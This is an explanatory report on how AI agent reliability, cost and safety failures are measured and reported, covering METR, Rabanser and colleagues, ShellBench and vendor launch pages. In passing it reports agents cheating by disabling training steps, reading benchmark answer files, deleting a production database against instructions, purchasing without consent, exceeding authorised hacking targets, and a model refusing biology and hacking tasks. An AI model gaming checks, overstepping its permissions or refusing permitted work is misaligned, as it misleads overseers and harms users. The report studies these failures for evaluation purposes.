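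METR gave six models the contest's record from March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000 per run on computing and operating costs. The models' estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At the human rate, $3,300 buys an improvement of about 1.3%. Closer checks showed that the apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while a person would achieve about 4% for $10,000.

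The models also tried to cheat several times, for example by turning off parts of the training just before it finished. Without the checks, METR would have credited them with progress that nobody could use.

METR considers its estimate of human costs very uncertain. The comparison may also understate the models' horizons, because the models started from a program that volunteers had already improved dozens of times. If $2,500 is an average over the whole contest, it includes early improvements that were probably easier to find. By March 2026, a further 1% improvement might have cost a person much more.

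The experiment tested older models working alone. In real research, people usually direct AI tools, and a skilled person might get more from an agent by choosing when to use it. METR cautions that this isn't guaranteed, because some of its earlier studies found that people using AI did worse than people without it. The expenditure horizon is therefore good evidence about whether to let an agent work alone with a budget, but weak evidence about whether to buy one for a researcher to use.

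### Are finished tasks getting cheaper?

Agents now take on much longer tasks, which need more computation. Toby Ord objected that METR's graphs of time horizons leave out what the work costs. He estimates that over seven years models grew about 4,000-fold in size and the number of tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Hardware and software improved greatly over the same period, so costs rose by much less than this growth alone would have caused, but an agent that can do a week's work could still cost too much for an employer to use.

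Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* accepts part of this argument, namely that harder tasks often take more steps and that training a model to do them doesn't remove those steps. But it argues that there is little data on what such training costs, and that the training methods have probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's first reasoning models.

An essay from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that leading models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost for the same work, and that this share hasn't risen as the tasks have become longer. On this view, bills have grown because agents do more work, so cost isn't a separate obstacle to automation.

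The cost of checking could change that conclusion. Suppose an attempt costs 3% of the human price and succeeds half the time, and checking it takes a person a fifth of the time the task would take to do by hand. Each accepted result then costs 46% of the human price ((3% + 20%)/0.5). The agent is still cheaper, but it saves about half the cost of the work rather than nearly all of it.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year for leading models on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. They also point out that much of the progress in top scores came from using more expensive models. Someone who always wants the best score may therefore pay more each year, even though last year's best score has become much cheaper.

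Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimated an even faster fall, about 13-fold a year since 2023, on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games of skill. Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in their summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, the cheapest way to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for about 0.04 cents a question. The price of a given level of performance fell about 75-fold a year when that level was new, slowing to 4.7-fold a year after two years.

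In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much slower decline using a different measure, the price per token for models of equal capability. Zhu estimated it from 21,024 published prices and a capability scale built from benchmark scores. This capability-adjusted price fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026 (95% interval 10% to 59%), while the prices of individual models fell by only about 7% a year. Nearly all the benefit came from new models that were more capable but cost about as much as the ones they replaced. Half of the decline in the capability-adjusted price happened in two months of 2025, and it didn't fall between January and July 2026.

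These results are compatible because Roodman tracked the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu estimated prices across the whole range of models on sale. A customer who switches whenever a cheaper model becomes good enough may get savings closer to Roodman's figure, while one who stays with the same model gets almost none.

Models differ in how many tokens they use, so the price per token doesn't determine the price per task. The August version of Zhu's paper included a finding about the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew that finding in November. The revised paper gives three estimates for different periods, equivalent to a rise of 36% a year, a rise of 120% a year and a fall of 38% a year. The intervals for all three include no change.

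The estimates are so uncertain mainly because of how Zhu had to calculate them, by multiplying each model's price by the number of output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had measured those tokens only once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu applied the same counts to every earlier month. The calculation therefore can't show changes in how many tokens a model uses. It also covers only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, so it can't be used to test Roodman's finding. Zhu recommends measuring token use every month.

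Even a reliable series of this kind would cover only part of the cost of delegated work. Benchmark questions come with answer keys, so checking the answers costs almost nothing. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. If Astra's token costs fell 13-fold while a human check still cost $10, the price of a finished ShellBench errand would fall by 9%, from $17.76 to $16.14. Reducing the cost of the check to $9 would save almost the same amount.

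## Does an agent fail predictably, and how much harm does it do?

In the examples above, human checks made up most of the cost of a finished errand. A user could skip many of those checks if the agent gave good warning of its failures or if its failures did little damage. Two agents with the same pass rate can differ greatly in both respects.

Rabanser and colleagues proposed a set of measures for such differences. They looked at how engineers judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power, cars, railways and other fields where failures can kill people, and found four recurring concerns:

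- Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way each time under the same conditions.
- Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change.
- Predictability is whether anyone can tell in advance when it is likely to fail.
- Safety, which they use in a narrow sense, is how much harm its failures do.

Engineers in these fields set numerical targets for the most harmful failures. The US Federal Aviation Administration aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours and allows less serious failures to happen more often. The paper also cites a probability of dangerous failure below one in 100,000 for the strictest of the four levels in IEC 61508, a standard for industrial safety equipment, though the standard's own range for that level is one in 100,000 to one in 10,000. Testing alone can rarely show that failure rates are this low, so engineers also limit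 the damage a failure can do. For example, many safety systems switch to a reduced but safe mode when uncertainty is too high.

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet apply this definition to agents in general, because the field hasn't agreed on what counts as a failure or what mix of tasks an agent will face. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) argues for assessing reliability for specified users and conditions of use. This is more practical for a company with a particular job in mind, since it can define both. Zhao also separates reliability from safety, because frequent harmless errors make a system less reliable without making it dangerous.

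### Twelve measures

The study divides the four concerns into twelve measures. Each runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

| Concern | Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all pass or all fail |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in the same proportions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take their actions in the same order |
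| | Resources | How little the cost, time and number of calls vary between runs |
| Robustness | Faults | The share of accuracy that remains when tools time out or return errors |
| | Environment | The share that remains when data formats or field names change |
| | Wording | The share that remains when someone rephrases the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate |
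| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | How close stated confidence comes to the result of each task |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the breaches are when they happen |

The two action measures can give different results. Suppose an agent looks up the customer, then the order, then issues a refund. In another run, it looks up the order before the customer. The runs score 1 on the mix of actions, which is identical, but only 0.33 on the sequence, because two of the three steps are in different places. Both runs may be correct, but an auditor would have to follow two procedures.

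For outcome consistency, evaluators run each task several times and record the share p of runs that succeed. Then

outcome consistency = average over tasks of (2p − 1)²

A task scores 1 if its runs all pass or all fail, and 0 if they split evenly. An 80% success rate gives 0.6², or 0.36, and a 20% success rate gives (−0.6)², which is also 0.36. Unlike pass^k, which counts only repeated success, this measure also counts repeated failure as consistency, so it has to be read alongside the pass rate.

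The score also determines how likely two runs of a task are to give the same result. That probability is p² + (1 − p)², which always equals (1 + score)/2 and is 68% at a success rate of either 20% or 80%. With few runs, though, the observed score tends to be too high. An agent with an even chance on every task should score 0, but with five runs per task it would average 0.2, because five runs can't split evenly and chance often makes the split more uneven than 3 to 2.

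The version of the paper published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026 corrects an error in the preprint's formula for outcome consistency. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the old formula gave zero to any task with both successful and failed runs. A task with four successes in five runs scored 0 instead of 0.36. Outcome-consistency figures taken from the preprint, including any in press articles, are therefore too low.

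### Can a user rely on an agent's stated confidence?

To measure predictability, the team asked each agent after every task how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that its work was correct. Calibration measures how closely this confidence matches the agent's actual success rate. To calculate it, the evaluator groups tasks by stated confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, averages the gaps weighted by group size, and subtracts the result from 1.

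Poor calibration makes it hard to set rules based on an agent's stated confidence. In the paper's example, a team automatically blocks any code change that an agent is more than 85% confident contains a bug. If the agent is right only 55% of the time when it states 90% confidence, the rule blocks many good changes.

Discrimination uses pairs of tasks, one that succeeded and one that failed, and gives the share in which the success had the higher confidence. Random confidence scores 0.5. The Brier score combines both qualities:

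Brier score = 1 − average of (confidence − result)²

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. (The usual Brier score is the average itself, so lower is better, but the study subtracts it from 1.)

The paper compares an agent that always states 70% confidence with one that states 95% when it is right and 30% when it is wrong. If both succeed on 70% of tasks, they score as follows:

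| | Always 70% | 95% if right, 30% if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.00 | 0.875 |
| Discrimination | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.79 | 0.97 |

The agent that always states 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. With the other agent, a user could check only the 30% of results with low confidence and catch every failure. At $10 a check, that would reduce the average cost from $10 to $3 per result.

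### Fifteen models over two years

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the study doesn't cover the current leaders. They used the 165-question validation set of GAIA, whose questions need web browsing, calculation or reading files. They also used τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, but only the 26 airline tasks that other researchers had verified after finding errors in the rest.

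Each model attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where possible. The team then ran the tasks again with reworded requests, changed data formats, and faults in a fifth of the agent's calls to tools and other software. The team also closed several loopholes in GAIA. Princeton reports that agents could open a file containing the right answers, and in many cases had gone straight to websites that held copies of the benchmark.

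The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. The overall score rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

Some of that slow growth comes from how the score works. On the tracker, every agent already has a robustness score of at least 0.84, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. A gain of 0.1 in reliability also isn't comparable to a gain of 10 percentage points in accuracy. The separate measures are better evidence of what has improved.

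The corrected scores show more outcome consistency than Rabanser and colleagues suggest when they describe it as low across all models. The four most accurate agents on the tracker, with pass rates from 74.6% to 80.0%, score between 0.81 and 0.87. After a correction for the small number of runs, two runs of the same task would give the same result about 88% to 92% of the time. The least accurate agent, with a pass rate of 16.7%, scores 0.80, higher than ten of the other 14, mainly because most of its runs fail.

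Outcome consistency is more informative when comparing agents with similar pass rates. Two agents on the tracker pass about 50% of the time, but their outcome consistencies are 0.55 and 0.67. Two runs of the same task would have the same result about 72% of the time for the first agent and 79% for the second.

Agents usually chose the same kinds of action from run to run but took them in different orders. Their costs also varied widely, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to attempt a task.

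Calibration improved noticeably in newer models, particularly Anthropic's. However, every model was still overconfident on τ-bench, and Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA.

Discrimination improved less evenly. On τ-bench it generally rose in newer models, but for most of them, stated confidence was still about as useful as a random number for deciding which results to accept. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did modestly better. On GAIA, stated confidence helped somewhat to identify failures for most models, but it was not reliably more useful in newer models than in older ones, and in some it was less useful.

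Only three of the 15 agents on the tracker get a better Brier score than they would by always stating their own average success rate. An agent that did this would score 1 − P(1 − P), where P is its average success rate, without distinguishing between tasks. The most accurate agent passes 80.0% of the time and scores 0.81, below the 0.84 it would get this way. For the 12 agents that don't beat this baseline, a user who took the stated confidence at face value would do worse than one who ignored it and assumed the average success rate. Some of these users could still use the stated confidence to rank results, since most of the agents have a discrimination score well above 0.5.

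The team chose to ask agents for their confidence because customers of commercial models can do the same. A second model that reads the record of each attempt might give better warnings, but it would cost more and take longer.

### Rewording and faults

Rewording requests reduced accuracy more than technical faults did. The agents on the tracker kept 76% to 96% of their accuracy when GPT-4o rewrote the requests with typos, abbreviations and casual phrasing. Several models lost much more accuracy on GAIA than on τ-bench. A misread question in GAIA can send a web search in the wrong direction from the start, while a slightly misread customer service request in τ-bench still leads to one of a few possible actions.

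The rewritten requests weren't always equivalent to the originals. In one GAIA-style example, the agent has to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewritten version names France and Paris, so the agent has less to work out. Other rewrites may have lost details that the agent needed. The measure also compares only total accuracy, so an agent gets a perfect score even if it fails ten tasks it used to pass and passes ten it used to fail.

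Most agents scored close to 1 when tools failed, but the test was mild. In the paper's pseudocode, the test software retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery, so only 10.5% of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would reach the agent, affecting about 2% of its calls. The results are therefore good evidence that agents cope with an occasional error, but only weak evidence of how they would handle a long outage. Rabanser and colleagues also acknowledge that their changes to the environment cover only a small part of what agents will meet in use, and that they tested only one harness per benchmark.

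### Objections to measuring reliability separately

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs separate measures because a capable agent is sure to be reliable only if its accuracy is perfect, and current agents are far from that on realistic tasks.

As with pass^k, a very high success rate leaves little room for inconsistency. If an agent's average success rate is P, its outcome consistency must lie between (2P − 1)² and 1. That range is 0.96 to 1 at a 99% success rate, but 0.36 to 1 at 80%. Even an agent that scores 100% on a benchmark may not be robust, because it may fail when users word the same questions differently.

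Another objection is that variety can be desirable. A brainstorming tool shouldn't give the same ideas every time, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. According to the appendix, users can leave out or reweight any measure that conflicts with their goals. That is reasonable for the order of actions, but the objection hardly applies to outcome consistency, which records only whether each run passes. A tool that produced ten different good slogans in ten runs would score a perfect 1.

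The weights in the overall score are harder to defend. Rabanser and colleagues weight consistency, robustness and predictability equally, which they accept is a subjective choice. On the tracker, a different agent leads on each of the three, and the leader on robustness passes only 50.3% of its attempts. A buyer could justify choosing any of these three agents by changing the weights, so the overall score isn't much use for picking one. The team advises readers to look at the measures that matter for their own application.

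### Humanity's First Exam: simple questions, asked repeatedly

Models can be inconsistent even on questions that most people find easy. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, grouped into 136 families of four closely related variants. One task is to count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a photo that have no steam rising from them. Another is to name the colours of certain letters in a neon sign. The team works at Google, which makes some of the models tested.

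The top five models answer 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. On average, they succeed repeatedly on every variant in only 85.8% of the families, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. Even the best model falls short on about ten of the 136 families. Each of the five solves every family when one success in several attempts is enough, so these failures come from inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability.

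The models still do better than their single-attempt scores would suggest. If a family requires four successes on each of its four variants, a model that independently has a 97% chance of success on each attempt would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The top five do much better than that because their failures are concentrated in certain prompts. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers involve visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

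Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if a leading model's failure on it would look absurd. The 85.8% is therefore not an estimate of how often models fail at easy tasks in general. A random sample of easy questions would probably give higher scores.

The exam also tests models rather than agents. Each prompt gets a single reply, with no tools or harness. An agent might do better by enlarging part of the photo before counting the mugs. It might also do worse, because one misread detail early in a long task can spoil every later step.

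### How bad are the failures?

A pass rate also leaves out what happens when an agent fails. One file-management agent might occasionally put a document in the wrong folder, while another with the same pass rate occasionally deletes documents for good. The score that Rabanser and colleagues use for this combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how serious the breaches are:

safety score = 1 − (share of tasks with a breach) × (average severity of those breaches)

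GPT-4o reads the record of each attempt and judges whether the agent broke a rule and how severe the breach was. A low-severity breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If a task has several breaches, only the worst counts. An agent that breaks a rule in 6% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.5, scores 0.97.

On τ-bench, the newest models broke rules much less often than older ones, and most breaches had low or medium severity. The most common breaches were financial errors, such as a wrong charge or refund.

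The weights understate serious failures. A high-severity breach counts only four times as much as a minor one, so an agent that commits a high-severity breach in 1% of tasks gets the same score, 0.99, as one that commits a minor breach in 4%. The instructions given to GPT-4o also rate exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 on a ten-point scale, which the formula converts to medium severity. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because averaging would hide rare disasters, but the safety score is itself an average and can hide them too.

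They also argue that their measures could have given early warning of several real failures. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without the user's confirmation. The claim is plausible, but the team didn't test those systems before the failures, and choosing the right test is much easier afterwards.

More recently, Koc and colleagues found that 15.7% of all ShellBench runs failed at least one safety criterion, such as a ban on disclosing a private calendar entry. Of the 26,151 runs that met every correctness criterion, 2,589 (9.9%) still failed a safety criterion, so a user who checked only for correctness would have missed these failures.

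| Model | Failed a safety criterion, all runs | Failed a safety criterion, correct runs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.4% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 9.7% | 7.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 12.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 20.6% | 13.8% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.6% | 7.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 20.7% |

Gemini 4 Carbon and GPT-6 Luna have the same safety failure rate over all runs, but Gemini's is much higher among correct runs. Luna's safety failures happen more often in incorrect runs, which a check for correctness would reject anyway. Luna also gets far fewer tasks right, and those are probably the easier ones, so its 7.9% rate among correct runs may partly reflect tasks with fewer ways to go wrong.

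Some of these failures did no direct harm, because a run in which the agent left no files counted as failing every criterion, including the safety ones. Gemini left no files in more than 13% of its runs in Pi and in Claude Code. Excluding such runs lowers its overall failure rate from 20.6% to 15.8% but hardly changes Astra's. It also removes nearly all the difference between harnesses, whose average failure rates range from 14.5% to 17.5% over all runs but only from 14.3% to 14.7% over runs that left files.

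Other safety criteria partly measure whether an answer is complete. Among the tasks chosen for public release, the most-failed safety criterion requires a plan for collecting a child from school, and 422 of 531 attempts failed it. An answer that doesn't mention the child fails, as would one that schedules a call during the pickup. The team judged that an answer can fail six of the ten most-failed safety criteria in that group just by leaving something out. The next most-failed criterion involves more direct harm, with 214 of 531 attempts at a task about freight charges recommending a duplicate or incorrect payment.

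The judge model makes mistakes about safety too. In a sample of its verdicts on safety criteria, human graders agreed with 81 of 84 passes but only 10 of 17 fails. Across the benchmark, the judge passed 94.0% of safety criteria. If the sample's error rates hold there, the judge wrongly fails about 25 of every 1,000 criteria and wrongly passes about 34. These errors roughly cancel in the overall pass rate, but the judge would miss about half of the real failures. The sample is small, so these estimates are imprecise.

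ShellBench also doesn't grade failures by severity. Failing to mention a school run and making a duplicate payment each count as one failure, and Koc and colleagues say they had no principled way to measure harm.

The severity of failures can matter more than their frequency. Suppose one agent misfiles a document in 5% of its runs, and each mistake costs $1 to fix. Another agent deletes a shared folder in 0.1% of its runs, which costs $5,000 each time. The first agent's failures cost 5 cents per run on average and the second's cost $5, although the first fails 50 times as often. The second agent would have a 90% chance of completing a 100-run test without failing.

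## What do reports disclose, and what does a high-stakes decision need?

An agent that deletes a shared folder once in 1,000 runs may still be worth using, depending on what the folder is worth and what the other 999 runs earn. Suppose each success is worth G to a company and each undetected failure costs it L. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average result of a task is pG − (1 − p)L. Delegation pays only if that is above zero, which means

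p > L / (G + L)

If G is $50 and L is $5,000, the agent must succeed more than 99.0% of the time. At 98%, the company would lose $51 per task on average.

Checking the results lowers the threshold. Let h be the cost of checking one result and m the share of failures that the reviewer misses. If a caught failure costs nothing more and the reviewer never rejects good work, delegation pays when

p > (mL + h) / (G + mL)

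A $10 review that catches 90% of failures (m = 0.1) brings the threshold down from 99.0% to about 92.7%.

The review prevents an average loss of 0.9 × (1 − p) × $5,000 per task, which is less than the review's $10 cost once p exceeds 99.78%. The company should therefore have people do the work if the agent succeeds less than 92.7% of the time, review every result if it succeeds between 92.7% and 99.78% of the time, and skip the review if it succeeds more often than that.

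The two thresholds need very different amounts of evidence. If an agent completes 40 different tasks without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that its success rate is above 92.7%. For the company to be equally confident that the rate is above 99.78%, the agent would have to complete about 1,350 different tasks without a failure.

### When one failure is ruinous

These thresholds come from an average, in which the profits from many successes can offset an occasional failure. That is reasonable if the company can survive the failure. Suppose instead that a sole trader has a business worth $20,000 and uses an agent that earns $50 a task, with a 0.1% chance each time of a mistake that closes the business. The average gain is about $30 a task, so using the agent is worthwhile by the formula, but the business has a 63% chance of closing within 1,000 tasks.

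For failures like this, it makes more sense to set an acceptable risk for all the planned work. If the trader will accept a 1% chance that the business closes at some point during 1,000 tasks, the chance per task must be no more than about one in 100,000. Showing that by testing alone would take about 300,000 attempts, so the trader would do better to limit what the agent can do, for example by blocking large payments.

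Some harms, such as the exposure of a patient's records, have no obvious price, but the threshold depends heavily on L. Raising L from $5,000 to $50,000 moves the threshold from 99.0% to 99.9%, which allows only a tenth as many failures. A buyer therefore needs to know the number of severe failures and the number of attempts, as well as the overall success rate.

### How much reliability does a reviewer add?

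A person who approves each output can catch some of an agent's mistakes, so an unattended agent needs to be more reliable. If an agent is right 90% of the time and a reviewer catches 90% of its mistakes, one task in 100 ends in an undetected failure. An unattended agent would need a 99% success rate to match that. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends that evaluators state whether their results are meant to support use with human approval or unattended use.

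The benefit depends heavily on how many failures the reviewer catches. With the same $50 gain, $5,000 loss and $10 review, the thresholds are:

| Share of failures caught | Success rate the agent needs |
|---|---|
| No review | 99.0% |
| 25% | 98.9% |
| 50% | 98.4% |
| 80% | 96.2% |
| 90% | 92.7% |
| 99% | 60.0% |

A reviewer who catches half the failures barely changes the standard the agent has to meet. Most of the benefit comes from catching more than 80% of them.

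The 90% in the example is invented, and the studies described so far give only indirect evidence of how well human reviewers perform. The experts in DMAIC-Bench often disagreed about agents' behaviour. The human graders in Koc and colleagues' study agreed more often when judging narrow true-or-false criteria, and failed to reach a majority on only 12 of 290 decisions. When reviewers disagree, some of them must be wrong, but this doesn't show how many failures they would let through in ordinary work.

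OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's launch page from September 2026, gives more direct evidence about an automatic reviewer. It reports results with and without Auto-review, a safeguard that can refuse an agent's actions. On computer tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to provoke misbehaviour, Auto-review cut the rate of bad outcomes for GPT-5.6 Sol by about 80%, from 22.0% to 4.3%. For GPT-6 Astra, it cut the rate by only a quarter, from 2.4% to 1.8%.

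The second reduction is small enough that chance may explain much of it. But a reviewer may well catch a smaller share of a better agent's failures, because fewer of them are obvious. If so, a company can't assume that a catch rate measured on last year's agent will hold for this year's. These figures also don't show how often Auto-review blocked harmless actions, and they cover misbehaviour, not ordinary mistakes such as a wrong total.

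A company can measure how well its reviewers catch failures by planting known failures among the results they check. If a reviewer catches all 29 of 29 planted failures, the company can be 95% confident that the reviewer catches more than 90% of failures of that kind. The planted failures should resemble the agent's real ones, because a reviewer may always notice a missing page but rarely notice a wrong supplier.

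Planted failures might also help reviewers stay attentive. If an agent succeeds 99% of the time and each check takes ten minutes, a reviewer spends about 17 hours checking for every real failure. After weeks of approving correct results, many people would probably start to skim.

An approval protects the company only if it comes before the agent acts. The reviewer needs to see the proposed action as well as the finished document, because an agent can write a correct itinerary and still send it to the wrong person.

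### What launch tables and leaderboards state

A buyer who wants to apply these thresholds has to start from published figures. The table compares OpenAI's launch page, Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Princeton's reliability tracker and ShellBench. Vals AI runs its own tests of other companies' models.

| Source | Attempts and consistency | Harness and effort | Time and cost | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
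| OpenAI | One score per test; for SRE-Bench, success in one attempt and within four | Best score at any effort; harness notes for some tests | Minutes per task for OSWorld 2.0; token prices | No intervals in the results tables |
| Vals AI | Terminal-Bench 2.1 score with and without help from fallback models | Maximum effort; limit of 128,000 output tokens | Total cost of a test of AI research skills | A margin of error beside scores |
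| Princeton | Five runs per task; outcome consistency | One harness per benchmark | How much time and cost vary between runs, but not the amounts | No intervals on the leaderboard |
| Koc and colleagues | Three attempts per setting; pass@3 and pass^3 | Five harnesses with versions; three effort levels | Estimated cost per attempt; median time per harness | Standard deviation between attempts; intervals for some comparisons |

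OpenAI states on its launch page that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". This disclosure is useful, but reporting the maximum makes scores look better than a customer should expect. The best of three effort settings, like the best of several runs, is partly due to chance. Even if effort made no difference and scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three would average about 1.7 points above the true rate. A customer also has to choose a setting before knowing which will do best on their task. On ShellBench, Astra's score for a single harness and effort level ranged from 53.7% to 66.7%, and a table of maximum scores would show only the 66.7%.

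On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code, Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four. Those are the right figures for judging a dangerous ability. A security firm that wanted to delegate such work every day would need pass^4, the chance that all four attempts at a task succeed, which isn't in OpenAI's results tables. If the attempts are independent, the two published figures imply that pass^4 is between about 61% and 74%. It would be about 74% if Astra always solved 70% of the tasks and had a 59% chance on each of the rest, and about 61% if it had an 89% chance on each of 99.2% of the tasks and no chance on the rest.

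The page reports elapsed time for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. In simulations, Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6%, while GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. The results table labels these as partial scores, which can include credit for half-finished tasks, so someone who needs finished work can't treat 72.6% as a pass rate.

Astra also scored 0.0% on a test of how often a model goes beyond its authorised target when a hacking task is difficult or impossible. Sol, tested without its usual safeguards, did so in 48% of cases. That is a large improvement, but the results table doesn't give the number of cases. If there were 50, zero violations would support a claim that the true rate is below about 6%. With 5,000, that limit would fall to about 0.06%.

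A single extra line on Vals AI's page makes its result much more useful. Claude Fable 5.1 often refuses tasks related to biology or hacking, so Vals AI ran it with two older Claude models as fallbacks. The combination scored 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, or 79.03% if every task that needed a fallback counts as a failure. Fallbacks were involved in 23 of 267 results, and the two scores imply that 16 of those 23 passed. A customer with the same fallbacks can expect roughly the higher score, while someone comparing Fable with another model needs the lower one.

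Anthropic's reporting on an earlier version had a similar complication. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency's review of the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reports that Fable 5 fell back to Claude Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its Terminal-Bench attempts. Unless otherwise noted, the card's coding scores are averages over five attempts at maximum effort. Averaging reduces the effect of luck, and the five attempts already give Anthropic the results it would need to calculate pass^5. But the card takes other companies' scores from those companies' publications, so two scores in the same row may come from different harnesses and different numbers of attempts.

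Even a well-documented setting can be reported incorrectly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) first stated that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench at maximum effort. According to the card's list of changes, this was corrected to high effort two days after publication.

### What official guidance asks for

The main US guidance, NIST's AI 800-2, is voluntary and appears from its published status to still be a draft. NIST announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) still linked to the draft.

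AI 800-2 covers how to choose a benchmark, run it and report the results. DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language article, explains that AI 800-2 asks evaluators to document settings such as reasoning effort and temperature. It also gives an example of an agent budget of 500,000 weighted input and output tokens. Such a budget stops one system from beating another simply by using more computation.

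According to Princeton University's comment, the draft also suggests publishing results for individual test items and treats the release of full records of attempts as an emerging practice, but it presents the number of attempts per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Princeton asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement. It also wants reports to include the variation between runs of each task, the worst outcomes and the distribution of failures by severity. Reports should not, it says, present a single run as proof of reliable ability.

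Rabanser and colleagues wrote the comment, so it isn't independent support for their measures. Their request for repeated runs in every evaluation probably goes too far, since new tasks are more useful than repeats for estimating an average success rate. Evaluators who also need to measure consistency could often repeat only a sample of the tasks.

NIST has also published AI 800-3, which sets out a statistical method for estimating the uncertainty in benchmark scores and applies it to 22 models on three benchmarks. The benchmarks are sets of questions rather than agent tasks, so the results don't show how well the method works for long attempts with tools.

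The international network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. In its document, the network advises outside evaluators to compare automatic grading with human judgements on a representative sample, and to record every change they make to a test and its effect. ShellBench follows the first recommendation for individual criteria but not for whole tasks. The network's document does not cover agents, and refers readers instead to the NIST draft (AI 800-2), a METR protocol and research papers, including the one by Rabanser and colleagues. Of these, only the NIST draft is official advice.

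Article 55 of the EU's AI Act obliges companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to use up-to-date evaluations to find and reduce systemic risks from their models. Companies can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for these models. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the code requires evaluations to have internal validity (the test is sound), external validity (its results carry over to real conditions) and reproducibility (other people can repeat it).

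Those requirements could rule out some of the weak practices above, such as reporting a score from one lucky run, which isn't reproducible. But they concern large-scale dangers and don't oblige a developer to tell customers how often its agent will complete their invoices correctly or what each invoice will cost.

Buyers can make advice on reporting binding by writing it into contracts. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, plans to write evaluation checklists with NIST. The GSA has separately drafted a contract clause that would give the government the right to test a supplier's AI system for bias, truthfulness, safety and any other factors it chooses. A private buyer could ask for similar rights and require the supplier to disclose the figures that matter for the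 job.

### A one-page form

The form below lists what such a buyer could ask for. The right-hand column shows Koc and colleagues' figures for GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench. A dash means their paper gives no figure.

| Item | GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench |
|---|---|
| **Test** | |
| Tasks | 100 everyday errands |
| Attempts | 4,500 (3 per task at each of 3 effort levels in 5 harnesses) |
| Dates | 7–20 November 2026 |
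| Model and provider | gpt-6-astra, through OpenAI's own service |
| Harnesses | OpenClaw 2026.10.5, Pi 1.3.0, Hermes v2026.9.24, Codex 0.163.0, Claude Code 2.1.292, all unmodified |
| Retries inside the harness | — |
| Attempts that reached a limit | — |
| **Success** | |
| Pass rate | 62.5% (55.4% to 65.3% by harness) |
| Pass rate by effort | Low 60.1%, medium 63.2%, high 64.3% |
| 95% interval for the pass rate | — |
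| At least one success in three (pass@3) | 75.1% |
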